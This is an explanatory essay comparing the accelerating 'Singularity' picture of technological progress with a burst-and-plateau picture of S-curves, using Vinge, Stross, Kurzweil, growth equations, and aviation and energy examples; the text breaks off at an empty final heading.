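# The accelerando picture of technological progress and the case for bursts and plateaus

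## Two pictures of technological progress

Technological progress is growth in what people can do with tools, machines and methods. Forecasters tend to start from one of two pictures of it. In the accelerando picture, technological change as a whole keeps speeding up because each advance hastens the next. In the burst-and-plateau picture, progress comes in surges, each followed by a slower period as a technology nears its limits. Both pictures fit much of history, but they differ about what happens next. They differ most about machine intelligence, because a machine that could invent would be both a product and a cause of progress.

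### The accelerando picture

"Accelerando" is a musical direction to play gradually faster. The idea that technological progress accelerates is older than the term's use in this debate. The mathematician John von Neumann described a version of it to his colleague Stanislaw Ulam, who later paraphrased him as saying that technology and the mode of human life were changing ever faster, and that the change seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race", after which human affairs could not continue as people knew them. The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction's *Singularity* defines a mathematical singularity as a point where a graphed equation veers off towards infinity and stops giving useful results.

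Vernor Vinge, a mathematician at San Diego State University and science fiction writer, gave the word its present meaning. Vinge (1993), in *Vernor Vinge on the Singularity*, quoted the remark but thought that von Neumann had ordinary progress in mind, and that such progress alone would only produce technical riches that nobody properly absorbed. Vinge used "the Singularity" to mean the creation of intelligence greater than human, after which the old methods of prediction would fail.

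Vinge's argument starts from computer hardware, which had improved at a remarkably steady rate for decades. If this continued, people would have the means to create a superhuman intelligence within thirty years, whether through computers, large networks, close links between people and machines, or biology. He wrote that he would be surprised if it happened before 2005 or after 2030. (The thirty years ended in 2023, but the 2030 limit has not yet passed.) Such an intelligence would then drive progress much faster than humans do, and that progress would include building still more intelligent successors "on a still-shorter time scale".

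Vinge supported that last step with an analogy to evolution. Natural selection can test a new design only by letting animals live or die with it, but humans can imagine what would follow, so they solve many problems thousands of times faster. He argued that machines running the same mental simulations at much higher speed would open a gap as wide as the one between humans and other animals. The analogy shows that a better way of searching for solutions once made an enormous difference, but it doesn't show how much it helps to think faster when the slow step is an experiment or a factory.

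He also described how the argument could fail. If brains proved much harder to match than he hoped, people would be unable to automate the design work needed to improve hardware further, and its performance would start to level off in the early 2000s. There would be some very powerful machines, but none would ever "wake up". He wrote that people would probably remember this as a golden age, and that it would also be the end of progress.

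In *Accelerando* (2005), the British science fiction writer Charles Stross illustrates the accelerando picture through the history of one family. The book collects nine linked stories that *Asimov's Science Fiction* published between 2001 and 2004. They follow Manfred Macx, who starts out as a freelance inventor, then his daughter, then her son. The American Interest's *Humanity 2.0* (2007) called it the quintessential novel of the Singularity genre.

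In Stross's *Accelerando*, computing speeds up. Early in the book, the narrator adds up the solar system's processing power in MIPS (millions of instructions per second). The 45,000 babies born each day add 10²³ MIPS, and the 30 million microprocessors made each day add the same amount. Ten months later, most of the new processing power will come from machines. About ten years after that, the solar system will reach one MIPS per gram of matter, and then comes the singularity, "a vanishing point beyond which extrapolating progress becomes meaningless".

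The narrator puts the mass of the planets at 2 × 10²⁷ kilograms, so the threshold is 2 × 10³⁰ MIPS. Without acceleration, factories adding 10²³ MIPS a day would need about 55,000 years to reach it. To reach it in ten years, their daily output would have to double roughly every eight months. That is three times as fast as Moore's law, the observation by Intel's Gordon Moore that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. Extra factories could supply some of the difference.

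The doubling happens because thinking moves into machines, which then help to invent. Macx relies on software agents that borrow spare processor time and do part of his thinking for him. He gives his ideas away, and he has patented a method of using genetic algorithms, programs that breed and select variations on a design, to claim every possible version of an invention at once. More processors allow more thought, and more thought yields more inventions, including better processors. By the end, demand for processors has grown so much that a substantial part of the solar system's mass becomes what Fourmilab's review of the book calls computronium, matter engineered to do as much computing as its mass and energy supply allow. Macx wants this from the start. "If it isn't thinking, it isn't working", he complains of the planets, in a passage that Ellis reprints in *Morning computer making the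 moon compute*.

The novel's events span generations of one family, which makes it a fairly gentle version of the idea. Vinge (2005), in *Talk for Accelerating Change 2005, September 2005*, listed it under "soft takeoff", a transition that lasts years and whose beginning and end people might still argue over. A hard takeoff is over in a very short time.

### The burst-and-plateau picture

Stross was much more doubtful about the accelerando picture than readers assumed. *Shaping the future* (Stross, 2007), the transcript of a talk to a consultancy in Munich, describes how a new technological field speeds up "until it hits a plateau and slows down rapidly". The field's progress follows an S-curve, which starts like an exponential and flattens towards a ceiling. Stross drew one for the speed of travel and expected another for computing, because nobody is likely to build a circuit with more components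 than atoms.

Stross thought progress could continue elsewhere when one field reached a plateau. Around 1950, people who thought about the future focused on faster transport, but the large changes came in information processing, which few had considered. He regarded computers as "yesterday's future" by 2007 and expected the next surge to come from something else. He also mentioned a bleaker idea, which he credited to the Canadian novelist Karl Schroeder, that science might one day be finished, with every question either answered or physically impossible to answer. Progress as a whole would then plateau, but Stross thought this was a very long way off.

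Vinge's Singularity is a claim about an exception to this pattern. Stross asked what would happen if some new technology had a curve that never flattened, and artificial intelligence was the obvious candidate. To convey how strange that would be, he jokingly imagined spaceflight improving as steeply after the Apollo landings as it had before them, with a mission to Jupiter in 1982, a flight to Alpha Centauri by 1990 and a faster-than-light drive by 2000. The comparison is slightly unfair, because the speed of light is a known barrier and no comparable barrier is known just above human intelligence.

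Four years later he stated his view directly instead of posing it as a question. In *Three arguments against the singularity*, Stross (2011) expected neither a hard takeoff, nor a slow one, nor "any kind of AI-mediated exponential outburst". (The other two arguments concern copying minds into computers and the idea that the world is a simulation.) He argued that human-equivalent machines would have to come before superhuman ones. But human intelligence evolved to keep a primate alive, and it comes with laziness, moods and purposes of its own, which nobody wants in a machine they have paid for. If a machine were conscious, switching it off might count as killing, which would further deter builders. He therefore expected people to build helpful machines that respond to their needs but lack these other traits.

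This argument rests on what people will want rather than on any physical limit, and Vinge had already answered it. He argued that every advance in automation brings such an advantage in business and war that a law against it only ensures that someone else gets there first. One of Stross's own readers replied that he could name half a dozen people, himself included, who would build such a machine tomorrow. In *Stross on Singularity*, the economist Robin Hanson (2011), himself a sceptic about sudden self-improvement, objected that a machine can differ from a human in all these ways and still arrive soon, improve quickly and make the world economy grow much faster, and that Stross had addressed none of those questions. Hanson seems right, because the accelerando picture works as well with a tireless and obedient research assistant as with a wilful one. Stross conceded in a comment that he was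 tired of the Singularity's fans rather than convinced it would never happen.

Vinge (2007), in *What If the Singularity Does NOT Happen*, also described a possible plateau, an "Age of Failed Dreams" in which programmers never learn to exploit the hardware they have. Ever larger software projects fail, so customers stop asking for faster chips and manufacturers stretch out their schedules. Moore's law ends even though no physical barrier is in sight, and materials research stagnates without new computers to support it. This reverses the feedback in the accelerando picture, as each disappointment slows the next advance. Vinge still considered the Singularity the most likely future short of catastrophe, but he had become wary of extrapolating trends. Vinge (2005), in *Talk for USENIX'05, April 2005*, advised his audience not to believe a trend extrapolation, "however sophisticated". That advice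 is hard to reconcile with his 1993 paper, which based its dates largely on a trend extrapolation.

Another novelist, Kim Stanley Robinson, illustrates the rival picture in *2312*, published in 2012. The novel includes a history of the centuries before its story opens, and Slate's *What Will Be* lists the periods. A Dithering lasts from 2005 to 2060 and a Crisis until 2130. After a short Turnaround comes an Accelerando, from 2160 to 2220, which ends without having carried anyone beyond human understanding. A Ritard, the musical term for slowing down, follows from 2220 to 2270. Then the solar system breaks up into rival powers, with Mars and Earth in a cold war. The novel is not evidence that progress works this way, but it is a clear example of acceleration as a period with a beginning and an end.

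### Three growth equations

Much of the disagreement is about the shape of a curve, and people often don't make clear which curve they mean. A passage from Stross's earlier novel *Singularity Sky*, quoted in *Too Close to the Blowtorch of Progress* (Appell, 2025), has the rate of change going "exponential, rapidly tending toward infinity". Critics also conflate exponential growth with growth that reaches infinity. In *Singular Simplicity* (2008), the philosopher Alfred Nordmann equates the singularity with exponential growth worked through to its logical conclusion. But exponential growth never reaches infinity at any date, though a different kind of growth does.

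Let x be the level of some technology, t the time in years, and dx/dt the growth per year. Suppose x = 1 at the start and the constant k is 0.1.

Exponential growth obeys dx/dt = kx. x grows by the same percentage each year, so its doubling time never changes. The solution is x = e^(kt), and with k = 0.1, x doubles every 6.9 years for as long as the equation holds.

Hyperbolic growth obeys dx/dt = kx². The percentage growth rate is kx, so a technology twice as advanced improves at twice the percentage rate. Starting from x = 1, the solution is x = 1/(1 − kt). If k is 0.1 per year, the first doubling takes 5 years, the next 2.5, and the next 1.25. The infinite series of doublings takes 10 years in total, and at year 10 the formula reaches infinity. No real quantity can do that, so the equation must stop describing the world by then.

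Logistic growth, the standard form of the S-curve, obeys dx/dt = kx(1 − x/K), where K is the ceiling. While x is small compared with K, the term in brackets is close to 1 and growth is nearly exponential. As x approaches K, that term approaches 0 and growth slows toward zero. Starting from x = 1, the solution is x = K/(1 + (K − 1)e^(−kt)). Growth per year is greatest at the inflection point, where x is half the ceiling. With K = 10 and k = 0.1, x reaches that point at about year 22.

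| Year | Exponential | Hyperbolic | Logistic (K = 10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 1.65 | 2.0 | 1.55 |
| 9 | 2.46 | 10 | 2.15 |
| 10 | 2.72 | infinite | 2.32 |
| 22 | 9.0 | – | 5.0 |
| 50 | 148 | – | 9.4 |

Early figures provide very little evidence of where a ceiling lies. After five years the exponential and the logistic differ by about 6 percent, which an ordinary measurement error could hide. By year 50 they differ by a factor of nearly 16. With a ceiling of 100 instead of 10, the logistic would be at 1.64 after five years, and hardly any real data would be precise enough to distinguish it from the exponential.

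The equations also help to distinguish the claims. Vinge called his Singularity an "exponential runaway", but machines that build better machines at ever shorter intervals follow something closer to the hyperbolic curve. The ten-year countdown in *Accelerando* needs only fast exponential growth. Stross named the middle part of that book "Point of Inflexion", but he presumably did not mean it mathematically, since only the logistic curve has such a point, and it marks the start of the slowdown. The inventor Ray Kurzweil, the best-known advocate of the Singularity, bases his forecasts on an exponential trend in technological progress that he calls the law of accelerating returns. According to *The Singularity Is Far*, by the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, Kurzweil knows that every exponential is really an S-curve or something similar, and merely expects present trends to continue until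 they meet fundamental physical limits. If so, the two sides agree that K exists but disagree about how large it is and what happens as x approaches it.

### Three meanings of "progress"

People use "progress" for at least three different things, and the curve may have a different shape depending on which one x measures.

One measure of technological progress is the performance of a single kind of device, such as the number of transistors on a chip. Another is the best performance at a task using any technology. A line through the best values at each date is called an envelope curve, and it can keep rising even as the curve for each device flattens. A third measure is the effect on the economy and daily life, which depends on how many people use a technology and what they rearrange around it.

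A technology's performance can be a poor guide to its effects. In *Shaping the future*, Stross contrasted an experimental plane that flies at 1,000 kilometres an hour with thousands of airliners that carry millions of passengers a month at that speed. The social consequences come from the airliners, and he estimated that they take at least a generation to become obvious. By his rough figures, the average American travelled about 340 miles by rail in 1900 and about 16,000 miles a year by road and air when he spoke, although top speeds had barely risen since 1970. The comparison overstates the increase because it omits travel on foot or by horse in 1900, but distances almost certainly grew. In computing, by contrast, performance rose faster than its effects. Stross noted that processors had become vastly faster, but the problems they could solve had not grown in complexity to match, because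 the work a problem takes often rises much faster than its size.

The two pictures are not always about progress in the same thing, either. Von Neumann spoke of changes in the mode of human life, Moore counted transistors, and Vinge cared about the best available thinking, whether it came from a computer, a network or an altered brain. So a slowdown in chips would not be enough to refute Vinge, or faster chips enough to confirm von Neumann's view.

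Both pictures allow for every device to stop improving eventually. The accelerando picture holds only if successor technologies with higher ceilings arrive before the old ones stall, and each advance speeds up the search for the next by more than enough to offset the search's growing difficulty. The burst-and-plateau picture holds if successors come late or never, or if advances speed up the search too little to offset that difficulty.

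## Why a single technology slows down

An S-curve has two causes that act at the same time. Success attracts money and effort, which speeds up improvement, but every improvement leaves less room for the next. The first cause is stronger while a technology is young, and the second is stronger as the technology nears its limit.

### How an S-curve arises

The first versions of a technology are usually poor, but somebody still has to pay for them. The first jet airliner, De Havilland's Comet, entered service in 1952, and catastrophic crashes forced a redesign. Its more successful rival, the Boeing 707, started as a prototype for a military refuelling tanker, as the energy scholar Vaclav Smil recounts in IEEE Spectrum's *60 Years Ago This Month* (2018). Boeing was putting about $185 million into the airliner, $36 million more than the company's net worth, according to Fortune's *The selling of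 the 707* (1957). It eventually built just over 1,000. Sales on that scale pay for more engineers and testing, and airlines find out what breaks, so the next model is better and attracts more buyers.

The easy improvements to a technology run out. In *Design Drivers of Energy-Efficient Transport Aircraft*, the aeronautical engineer Mark Drela divides the sources of fuel economy into aerodynamics, structures and engines. Engines have improved the most since the 1950s, because jet engines were very new then. They are now as mature as the rest of the aircraft, so Drela expects further savings to require progress in all three areas at once.

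The logistic equation follows from these two causes in a simple model. Suppose better products earn more, so the effort put into a technology each year, dE/dt, is proportional to its performance x: dE/dt = ax. Suppose also that each unit of effort improves performance less as x nears the ceiling K: dx/dE = c(1 − x/K). Multiplying the two gives dx/dt = ac·x(1 − x/K), which is logistic growth with k = ac.

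In this model the return on effort falls from the beginning. At the inflection point, when yearly progress is fastest, a unit of effort produces half the improvement it did at the start, and at 90 percent of the ceiling it produces a tenth. Rising research costs can therefore be a sign of a coming plateau well before progress slows, but they don't show when it will come, because effort may keep growing for a long time. Real companies may also cut their budgets once returns disappoint, which would make the curve flatten more abruptly than a logistic.

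K can stand for three kinds of limit. Physical law may forbid anything better. Further improvement may be possible but cost more than it is worth. Or the technology may already be good enough for the people who use it. A compact disc, for example, samples sound 44,100 times a second, which captures every frequency humans can hear, so most listeners had little reason to pay for more.

A cost limit changes when fuel gets cheaper or someone finds a better design, and a demand limit changes when someone finds a use for the extra performance. A physical limit is fixed, but it applies only to devices that work in a particular way.

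### Ceilings set by physics

The French engineer Sadi Carnot worked out the ceiling for heat engines in 1824. A heat engine is any machine that turns heat into work, such as a steam engine or a gas turbine. It takes in heat Qh at a high temperature Th, turns part of it into work and releases the rest, Qc, at a lower temperature Tc. The second law of thermodynamics requires Qc/Tc to be at least as large as Qh/Th, so some heat always goes to waste. The share that becomes work cannot exceed

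η = 1 − Tc/Th

with both temperatures in kelvins, which start from absolute zero.

A modern coal plant uses steam at about 600 °C (873 K) and releases heat at about 30 °C (303 K), so its efficiency cannot exceed 65 percent. The best coal plants reach about 47 percent. A gas turbine burning at 1,600 °C has a limit of 84 percent, and the best gas plants, which use the turbine's exhaust to make steam for a second turbine, reach about 64 percent. Both kinds of plant are at roughly three-quarters of their limit, whereas Thomas Newcomen's steam engine of 1712 was less than 1 percent efficient.

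Much of the remaining gap will probably stay open. To reach the Carnot limit, an engine would have to take in heat without any temperature difference to drive the flow, and it would then run infinitely slowly and deliver no power. Engineers have made much of their progress by increasing Th, which raises the limit. Increasing Th also gets harder, because the gas in modern turbines is already hotter than the melting point of the blades, which survive only with constant cooling.

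Solar cells have a ceiling that the physicists William Shockley and Hans-Joachim Queisser calculated in 1961. An ordinary cell has a single junction, a boundary between two differently treated layers of a semiconductor. The semiconductor has a band gap Eg, the least energy that a photon, a particle of light, needs to free an electron. Photons with less energy pass straight through. Photons with more energy free one electron each, and the surplus becomes heat. The cell also has to emit some light, because anything that absorbs light radiates it as well, and these losses grow with the voltage V. The limit is the highest value, over all voltages, of

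η = qV × [Nsun(Eg) − Ncell(Eg, V)] / P

Here q is the charge of an electron and P is the power of the sunlight on each square metre. Nsun is the number of photons with energy above the band gap that arrive per square metre each second, and Ncell is the number that the cell emits.

A single-junction solar cell with a smaller band gap absorbs more photons but produces a lower voltage. The best compromise is a band gap of about 1.34 electronvolts, at which a cell can convert at most about 33.7 percent of ordinary sunlight into electricity. Bell Labs' silicon cell of 1954 converted about 6 percent. By 2025 the best silicon cells were close to 28 percent, and gallium arsenide held the single-junction record at 29.1 percent. Silicon has even less room to improve than the 33.7 percent limit suggests, because a further loss that Shockley and Queisser left out limits it to about 29.4 percent.

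Multi-junction cells pass the Shockley–Queisser limit by stacking several semiconductors. The top layer has a large band gap and absorbs the most energetic light, and the layers below absorb what passes through, so less energy turns into heat. By 2025, cells with a layer of perovskite, a cheap crystalline material, on top of silicon had reached nearly 35 percent efficiency. The German research institute Fraunhofer ISE reached 47.6 percent in 2022 with four junctions and concentrated sunlight, though concentration also raises the single-junction limit to about 41 percent, so the margin is smaller than it looks. The original limit still holds for cells with one band gap, while stacked cells have a higher limit, about 87 percent for an infinite stack under the strongest possible concentration.

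### Travel speed

Travel speed reached a plateau although no comparable law limited it. In *Shaping the future*, Stross placed the steepest part of its S-curve between 1920 and 1950 and the flattening after 1970. The official records support the plateau better than they support his account of the climb.

For most of history, a galloping horse was the fastest way to travel on land. The fastest racehorse on record ran a quarter of a mile at 70 km/h in 2008, according to Guinness World Records' *Fastest speed for a racehorse*. Robert Stephenson's locomotive was slower than that when it won the Rainhill trials of 1829, with a top speed of 48 km/h, according to Science Museum Group's *Stephenson's Rocket*. The speed of steam locomotives peaked in 1938, when Mallard ran at 201 km/h in England, still the highest ratified speed in Guinness World Records' *Fastest steam locomotive*.

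Aircraft were already more than three times as fast. The Macchi M.C. 72, a propeller-driven seaplane, averaged 709 km/h in 1934, according to Air & Space Magazine's *The Fastest Man Alive*. Five years later a Messerschmitt raised the record to 755 km/h, according to *Fritz Wendel (GER)*, a file kept by the FAI, the world governing body for air sports. That was a gain of 6.5 percent in five years, much slower than the doubling in less than a decade that Stross described for the 1930s. Propeller aircraft were approaching their own limit, because the blade tips move faster than the plane and reach the speed of sound first.

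Jets raised the speed record much further. On 28 July 1976 an American SR-71 Blackbird flew at 3,529.56 km/h, a record that still stood in 2016, according to FAI's *40 Years Ago Today*. FAI's *Eldon W. Joersz (USA)* now lists the record as "retired", but only because the federation changed its rules. Between 1939 and 1976 the record doubled about every 17 years on average. The Blackbird had been in service since 1966, so the technology reached its plateau before the 1976 record.

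Astronauts haven't become faster either. Artemis II, which carried four people around the Moon in April 2026, reached a top speed of 39,692 km/h, according to NASA officials. NDTV's *We Came In Fast And Hot* puts that about 210 km/h below the record Apollo 10 set in 1969. One of the astronauts cited an onboard reading of Mach 38.89, or 48,021 km/h. Both figures probably describe the same speed, because the conversion to 48,021 km/h uses the speed of sound at ground level. Sound travels more slowly in the cold upper atmosphere, where Mach 38.89 is about 39,700 km/h.

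A capsule falling back from the Moon always arrives at about this speed, so beating the record by much would require returning from farther away. Uncrewed spacecraft have kept getting faster. Stross's example was New Horizons, at 21 kilometres per second. The Parker Solar Probe has since reached about 176 kilometres per second with help from the Sun's gravity, according to IFLScience's *Artemis II was expected to break several records*.

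Airliner speeds rose sharply with the Boeing 707, then levelled off. The 707's arrival in 1958 raised speeds from about 560 to 950 km/h, according to The Geography of Transport Systems' *Boeing 707*. In 2009, MIT School of Engineering's *Why hasn't commercial air travel gotten any faster since the 1960s?* gave typical airliner cruising speeds of 480 to 510 knots (about 890 to 945 km/h), compared with 525 knots for the 707. Slate reported in 2011 that a flight from New York to Denver took 19 minutes longer than in 1983.

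The main reason is fuel. Drela starts from the Breguet relation, which for short and medium distances is roughly

fuel weight ≈ W × (D/L) × (TSFC/M) × (R/a)

W is the weight of the loaded aircraft without fuel, and D/L is the drag for each unit of lift. TSFC is the fuel the engines burn per hour for each unit of thrust, R is the distance, and a is the speed of sound. M is the Mach number, the plane's speed divided by the speed of sound. M is in the denominator because a faster plane runs its engines for less time, but flying faster also raises weight, drag and TSFC by enough to outweigh the fuel saved.

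Drag is a particular problem near the speed of sound. Air accelerates as it passes over a wing, so some of it becomes supersonic while the plane is still well below Mach 1. Shock waves form on the wing, and beyond a certain speed drag climbs steeply. Designers delay this by sweeping the wings back. Drela's approximate rule is cos Λ ≈ Mcrit/M, where Λ is the sweep angle and Mcrit is between 0.70 and 0.75 for modern wing sections. A Boeing 777 cruises at about Mach 0.84 with wings swept by 31.6 degrees, which fits the rule if Mcrit is 0.72. At Mach 0.95 the same wing section would need about 41 degrees, and a more sharply swept wing is heavier and costs more.

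Planes fly slower than they once did, partly to save fuel. Modern engines use less fuel because they send up to 93 percent of the air around the turbine instead of through it, but they are most efficient when the plane flies a little slower.

Airlines have to weigh fuel against time. A sceptics' blog, The NESS (2017), puts the best compromise at about Mach 0.85 and calculates that a six-hour flight at that speed would take 5 hours 22 minutes at Mach 0.95. If drag grows with the square of speed, saving those 38 minutes takes about 25 percent more fuel, not counting the extra fuel needed because of shock waves. Flying slower than Mach 0.85 would save fuel, and Drela's designs for a plane of the Boeing 737's size burn less at Mach 0.70 than at 0.80. But each plane would then make fewer trips, and passengers would spend longer on board.

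Concorde is the best evidence that airliner speeds reached an economic limit before a physical one. It carried passengers at just over twice the speed of sound from 1976 to 2003, but it served a small and expensive market, and many countries banned supersonic flight over land because of the noise. The steep rise in drag made the extra speed expensive, and it also helps to explain why airliners have stayed close to the same speed for six decades, through large changes in the price of fuel.

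### What improved after speed stalled

Aerospace hit what Stross called a "performance wall" around 1970 and went through a recession with heavy layoffs. He expected the same in computing once manufacturers could no longer fit more transistors on a chip. Computers would then become cheap commodities, and the industry would become as boring to outsiders as locomotive building. The interesting work would move to networking and software.

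The blogger Alex Harrowell quoted this forecast and objected to it in *no progress since 1970, except in minor fields*. The "minor fields" of his ironic title are cost, safety, reliability, capacity and efficiency. He proposed calling the performance wall "the threshold of significance", because civil aviation became economically and socially interesting only after it, when people who had watched films about air hostesses began to fly themselves. He thought the Boeing 737 and 747, automatic landing and the creation of Airbus mattered more than Concorde. Cheap flights then let Kenyan farmers send produce to Europe and arms dealers supply African wars.

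The safety figures support Harrowell, but the improvement began before speed stalled. Worldwide, passengers' risk of death per boarding fell from 1 in 350,000 in 1968–77 to 1 in 13.7 million in 2018–22. MIT News' *Study: Flying keeps getting safer* describes this as a "Moore's Law" of aviation, with the risk halving about every decade. According to *Airline Safety*, the risk per flight on the established US airlines in 1977–86 was a quarter of its level in the early 1970s and a tenth of its level in the early 1960s. The risk had therefore already fallen by a factor of 2.5 between the early 1960s and the early 1970s, before the improvement Harrowell had in mind.

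Average fares have also roughly halved, but The NESS attributes this more to deregulation than to technology. In 1979–86, the new jet airlines that deregulation brought into the US market had an average risk of death per flight twelve times that of the established airlines. The clearest technical gain is in fuel efficiency. According to Smil's comparison in IEEE Spectrum, the Boeing 787, which entered service in 2011, uses 70 percent less fuel per passenger-kilometre than the 707. That is an improvement of more than 2 percent a year over half a century, during which cruising speed fell slightly.

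Passenger numbers are the most direct test of when flying spread. Airlines carried roughly 30 million passengers in 1950 (one trip for about every 80 people on Earth), 310 million in 1970 (one for every 12) and 4.5 billion in 2019 (more than one for every two). Nearly all the added passengers came after 1970, as Harrowell would expect, but the annual growth rate was higher before then, at about 12 percent against less than 6 percent afterwards. He is right that flying became a mass activity after speed stalled, but its spread was well under way by then, and its growth rate was falling.

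The flat line for speed therefore shows that airlines and their passengers stopped paying for more speed. It doesn't show that aircraft had reached a physical limit, or that aviation had stopped improving or affecting society. But it does count against forecasts that simply extended the earlier rise.

A plateau counts more against the accelerando picture if further improvement would have helped people invent. A faster airliner would have done little to help anyone design the next one. But engineers design chips on computers, so a stall in computing could slow the search for its successor, even while cheap computers continued to spread and change daily life.

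## How successor technologies keep progress going

A series of vehicles raised people's top speed from the racehorse's 70 km/h to the Blackbird's 3,530 km/h. Steam locomotives, propeller planes and jets each improved for a while and neared a limit, and then something faster took over. The envelope curve keeps rising as long as a technology with a higher ceiling is ready when progress in the current one levels off.

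A successor usually starts out worse than the technology it will replace, as Stephenson's Rocket was slower than a good horse. Suppose an established technology has reached its ceiling of 10. A rival with a ceiling of 100 starts at 1, follows the logistic equation with k = 0.1 per year, and takes 24 years to reach 10. Until then the best available performance stays flat, and most buyers have little reason to switch. To avoid the pause, someone has to start on the successor decades before the old technology stalls.

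### Three schedules for successors

A simplified example shows how much depends on timing. Each successor has ten times the ceiling of the last and counts as arriving when it reaches that ceiling, and the example ignores its improvement before then. After n successors, the best performance is 10ⁿ times the first technology's ceiling. The first successor arrives after T years.

If the others follow at equal intervals, performance at time t is roughly 10^(t/T). That is exponential growth with a doubling time of T × log₁₀ 2, or about 0.3T. With T = 20 years, performance doubles every six years.

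If the first successor arrives after T years and each later interval is twice as long as the last, the nth successor arrives in year T(2ⁿ − 1). If each successor also multiplies performance by ten, performance after t years is about (1 + t/T)^3.3 times its starting level, because log₂ 10 is about 3.3. Performance rises forever, but its growth rate, about 3.3/(T + t), keeps falling. With T = 20, growth slows from about 8 percent a year in year 20 to 2 percent in year 140.

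If the first successor arrives at time T and each later interval is half as long as the last, the nth successor arrives at 2T(1 − 1/2ⁿ), and performance at time t is 1/(1 − t/2T)^3.3. This is hyperbolic growth, with infinitely many successors arriving by time 2T. The schedule becomes absurd before then, because with T = 20 years, the fourteenth successor would have to follow the thirteenth within a day.

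| Successor | Performance | Equal intervals | Each interval doubles | Each interval halves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | year 20 | year 20 | year 20 |
| 2 | 100 | year 40 | year 60 | year 30 |
| 3 | 1,000 | year 60 | year 140 | year 35 |
| 4 | 10,000 | year 80 | year 300 | year 37.5 |
| 5 | 100,000 | year 100 | year 620 | year 38.75 |

Continued progress also depends on how much each successor improves performance. Suppose successors arrive every 20 years, but the first improves performance by a factor of 10, the second by the square root of 10 (about 3.2), the third by the square root of that (about 1.8), and so on. Even though successors keep arriving, the envelope never rises above 100 times the first technology's ceiling.

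The dispute between the two pictures is therefore about when successors arrive and how large a step each one makes.

### Kurzweil's law of accelerating returns

In *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, Kurzweil (2001) accepts that any one "paradigm", his word for a method of solving a problem, follows an S-curve. He expects a new paradigm to take over as the old one nears its limit, so that the series of S-curves forms a continuing exponential. He gives two reasons: people use the best existing tools to develop the next ones, and a technology that becomes more cost-effective attracts more money for further development.

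The Australian science fiction writer Damien Broderick (2012) considered a similar idea in *Terrible Angels*. He asked what would follow if technological time were "a series of upwardly accelerating logistical S-curves", with each new curve taking over as the previous one levels off. Kurzweil extends the trend to predict when future developments will happen, but Broderick thought that such a series would leave people with no pattern on which to base their expectations.

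Kurzweil's best evidence comes from computing. Kurzweil plotted the speed of 49 calculators and computers per $1,000, adjusted for inflation, across the twentieth century. They belong to five generations:

- electromechanical calculators, such as those that processed the 1890 US census
- relay-based machines, such as the ones that broke German codes in the Second World War
- vacuum-tube computers, such as the one that CBS used to predict Eisenhower's election in 1952
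- computers built from separate transistors, which supported the first space launches
- computers built from integrated circuits, which put many transistors on one chip.

Moore's law describes only the fifth generation of computing technology. The computing power that $1,000 could buy doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years between 1950 and 1966, and every year by the time Ray Kurzweil was writing, so the growth was faster than exponential.

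He explains this with a small model in which V is computing power per dollar, W is the stock of knowledge about building computers, and N is spending on computing. Computing power per dollar is proportional to knowledge, so V = c₁W. Knowledge grows in proportion to the total computing power in use, so dW/dt = c₂NV. If spending is constant, V grows exponentially. If spending grows exponentially, the growth rate of V does too, making V a double exponential. (The solution printed in the essay simplifies to an exponential of t², which grows more slowly than the double exponential his equations lead to.) The curve he fitted to the data has a doubling time of about four years in 1900 and 1.2 years in 2000.

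The model leaves out sceptics' main worry, that new ideas get harder to find as knowledge grows. In its equations, a given amount of computing adds the same amount to knowledge however much people already know, and there is no equivalent of the ceiling K. Kurzweil therefore assumes that successors will keep arriving on time, so the model can't be evidence that they will.

A double exponential also stays finite at every date. Kurzweil acknowledges that growth rates "remain finite, albeit extraordinarily large", and by the Singularity he means change too fast for unenhanced humans to follow. He claims that the time between paradigm shifts halves every decade, a weaker claim than that it halves with each successor. Once successors are a year apart, more than ten have to arrive before the interval halves again. The intervals eventually shrink roughly like 1, 1/2, 1/3 and 1/4, and the sum of that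 series grows without limit, so infinitely many successors would take forever to arrive.

### What a successor needs

The transistor's replacement of the vacuum tube shows how one technology can succeed another. A vacuum tube controls a stream of electrons that a hot filament releases inside a sealed bulb. Tubes burned out, took up space and wasted power. ENIAC, the American computer completed in 1945, had about 18,000 of them and drew about 150 kilowatts. In Edge's *The Singularity*, Kurzweil describes how engineers shrank tubes until they couldn't make them any smaller without losing the vacuum. Bell Labs, the research arm of the American telephone monopoly, had a strong reason to look for something better because the company's network depended on tubes and mechanical relays.

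A plateau gives people a reason to look for a successor technology, but they also need knowledge and materials to build it with. In the 1930s, physicists worked out how electrons move through crystals, and during the war engineers learned to purify germanium and silicon for radar detectors. Neither group was trying to replace the vacuum tube in computers. Bell Labs drew on both advances when it made the first transistor, from germanium, in December 1947.

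Early transistors were noisy, weak and more expensive than tubes, so manufacturers needed customers who valued their other qualities. Hearing-aid users wanted small devices that didn't drain their batteries, and in 1952 Sonotone sold a hearing aid that combined a single transistor with two miniature tubes. The American military also paid high prices for light, robust electronics. These sales gave manufacturers practice, and the transistors improved. In 1959 IBM delivered the 7090, a transistor version of its tube-based 709 that ran about six times as fast and cost about half as much to rent.

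Supersonic airliners had several of the same advantages. Ordinary jets had reached their plateau, and air forces already knew how to fly faster than sound. The British and French governments paid to develop Concorde, which had a niche among travellers willing to pay very high fares to cross the Atlantic in about three and a half hours. But only 14 Concordes entered airline service, and nobody built an improved model. The American company Boom flew a small demonstrator faster than sound in January 2025, but airlines still fly all their passengers at subsonic speeds.

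The difference seems to be whether practice could fix the technology's problems. Transistors were expensive and unreliable because manufacturers were new to making them. Building another hundred Concordes would have made each plane cheaper but would hardly have reduced the drag or the sonic boom. A niche helps a successor spread only if sales there pay for fixing the problems that keep it out of larger markets.

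Whether people will pay for the next step also depends on how much more of the current technology they use when it gets cheaper. In *Singularity review repost* (2012), the economist John Quiggin relates this to the elasticity of demand for computation, the percentage by which use rises when the price falls by 1 percent. If the elasticity is a constant ε, halving the price multiplies total spending by 2^(ε − 1). Spending rises by 41 percent if ε = 1.5, which leaves more money for research. If ε is only 0.5, spending falls by 29 percent, and computing becomes a nearly free good in an economy that otherwise carries on as before.

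Quiggin thought the elasticity was a little above one. J. W. Mason replied in a comment on the post that official statistics push the estimate towards one, because they count a faster computer as a larger quantity of computing sold at a lower price. He noted that the dollar value of the computers in use in the United States had risen only 3 percent between 2001 and 2011, and concluded that there would be no singularity. That conclusion was premature, because the later boom in AI chips shows how quickly a new use can raise demand, which neither man could have seen in the figures for the old uses.

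### Objections to Kurzweil's argument

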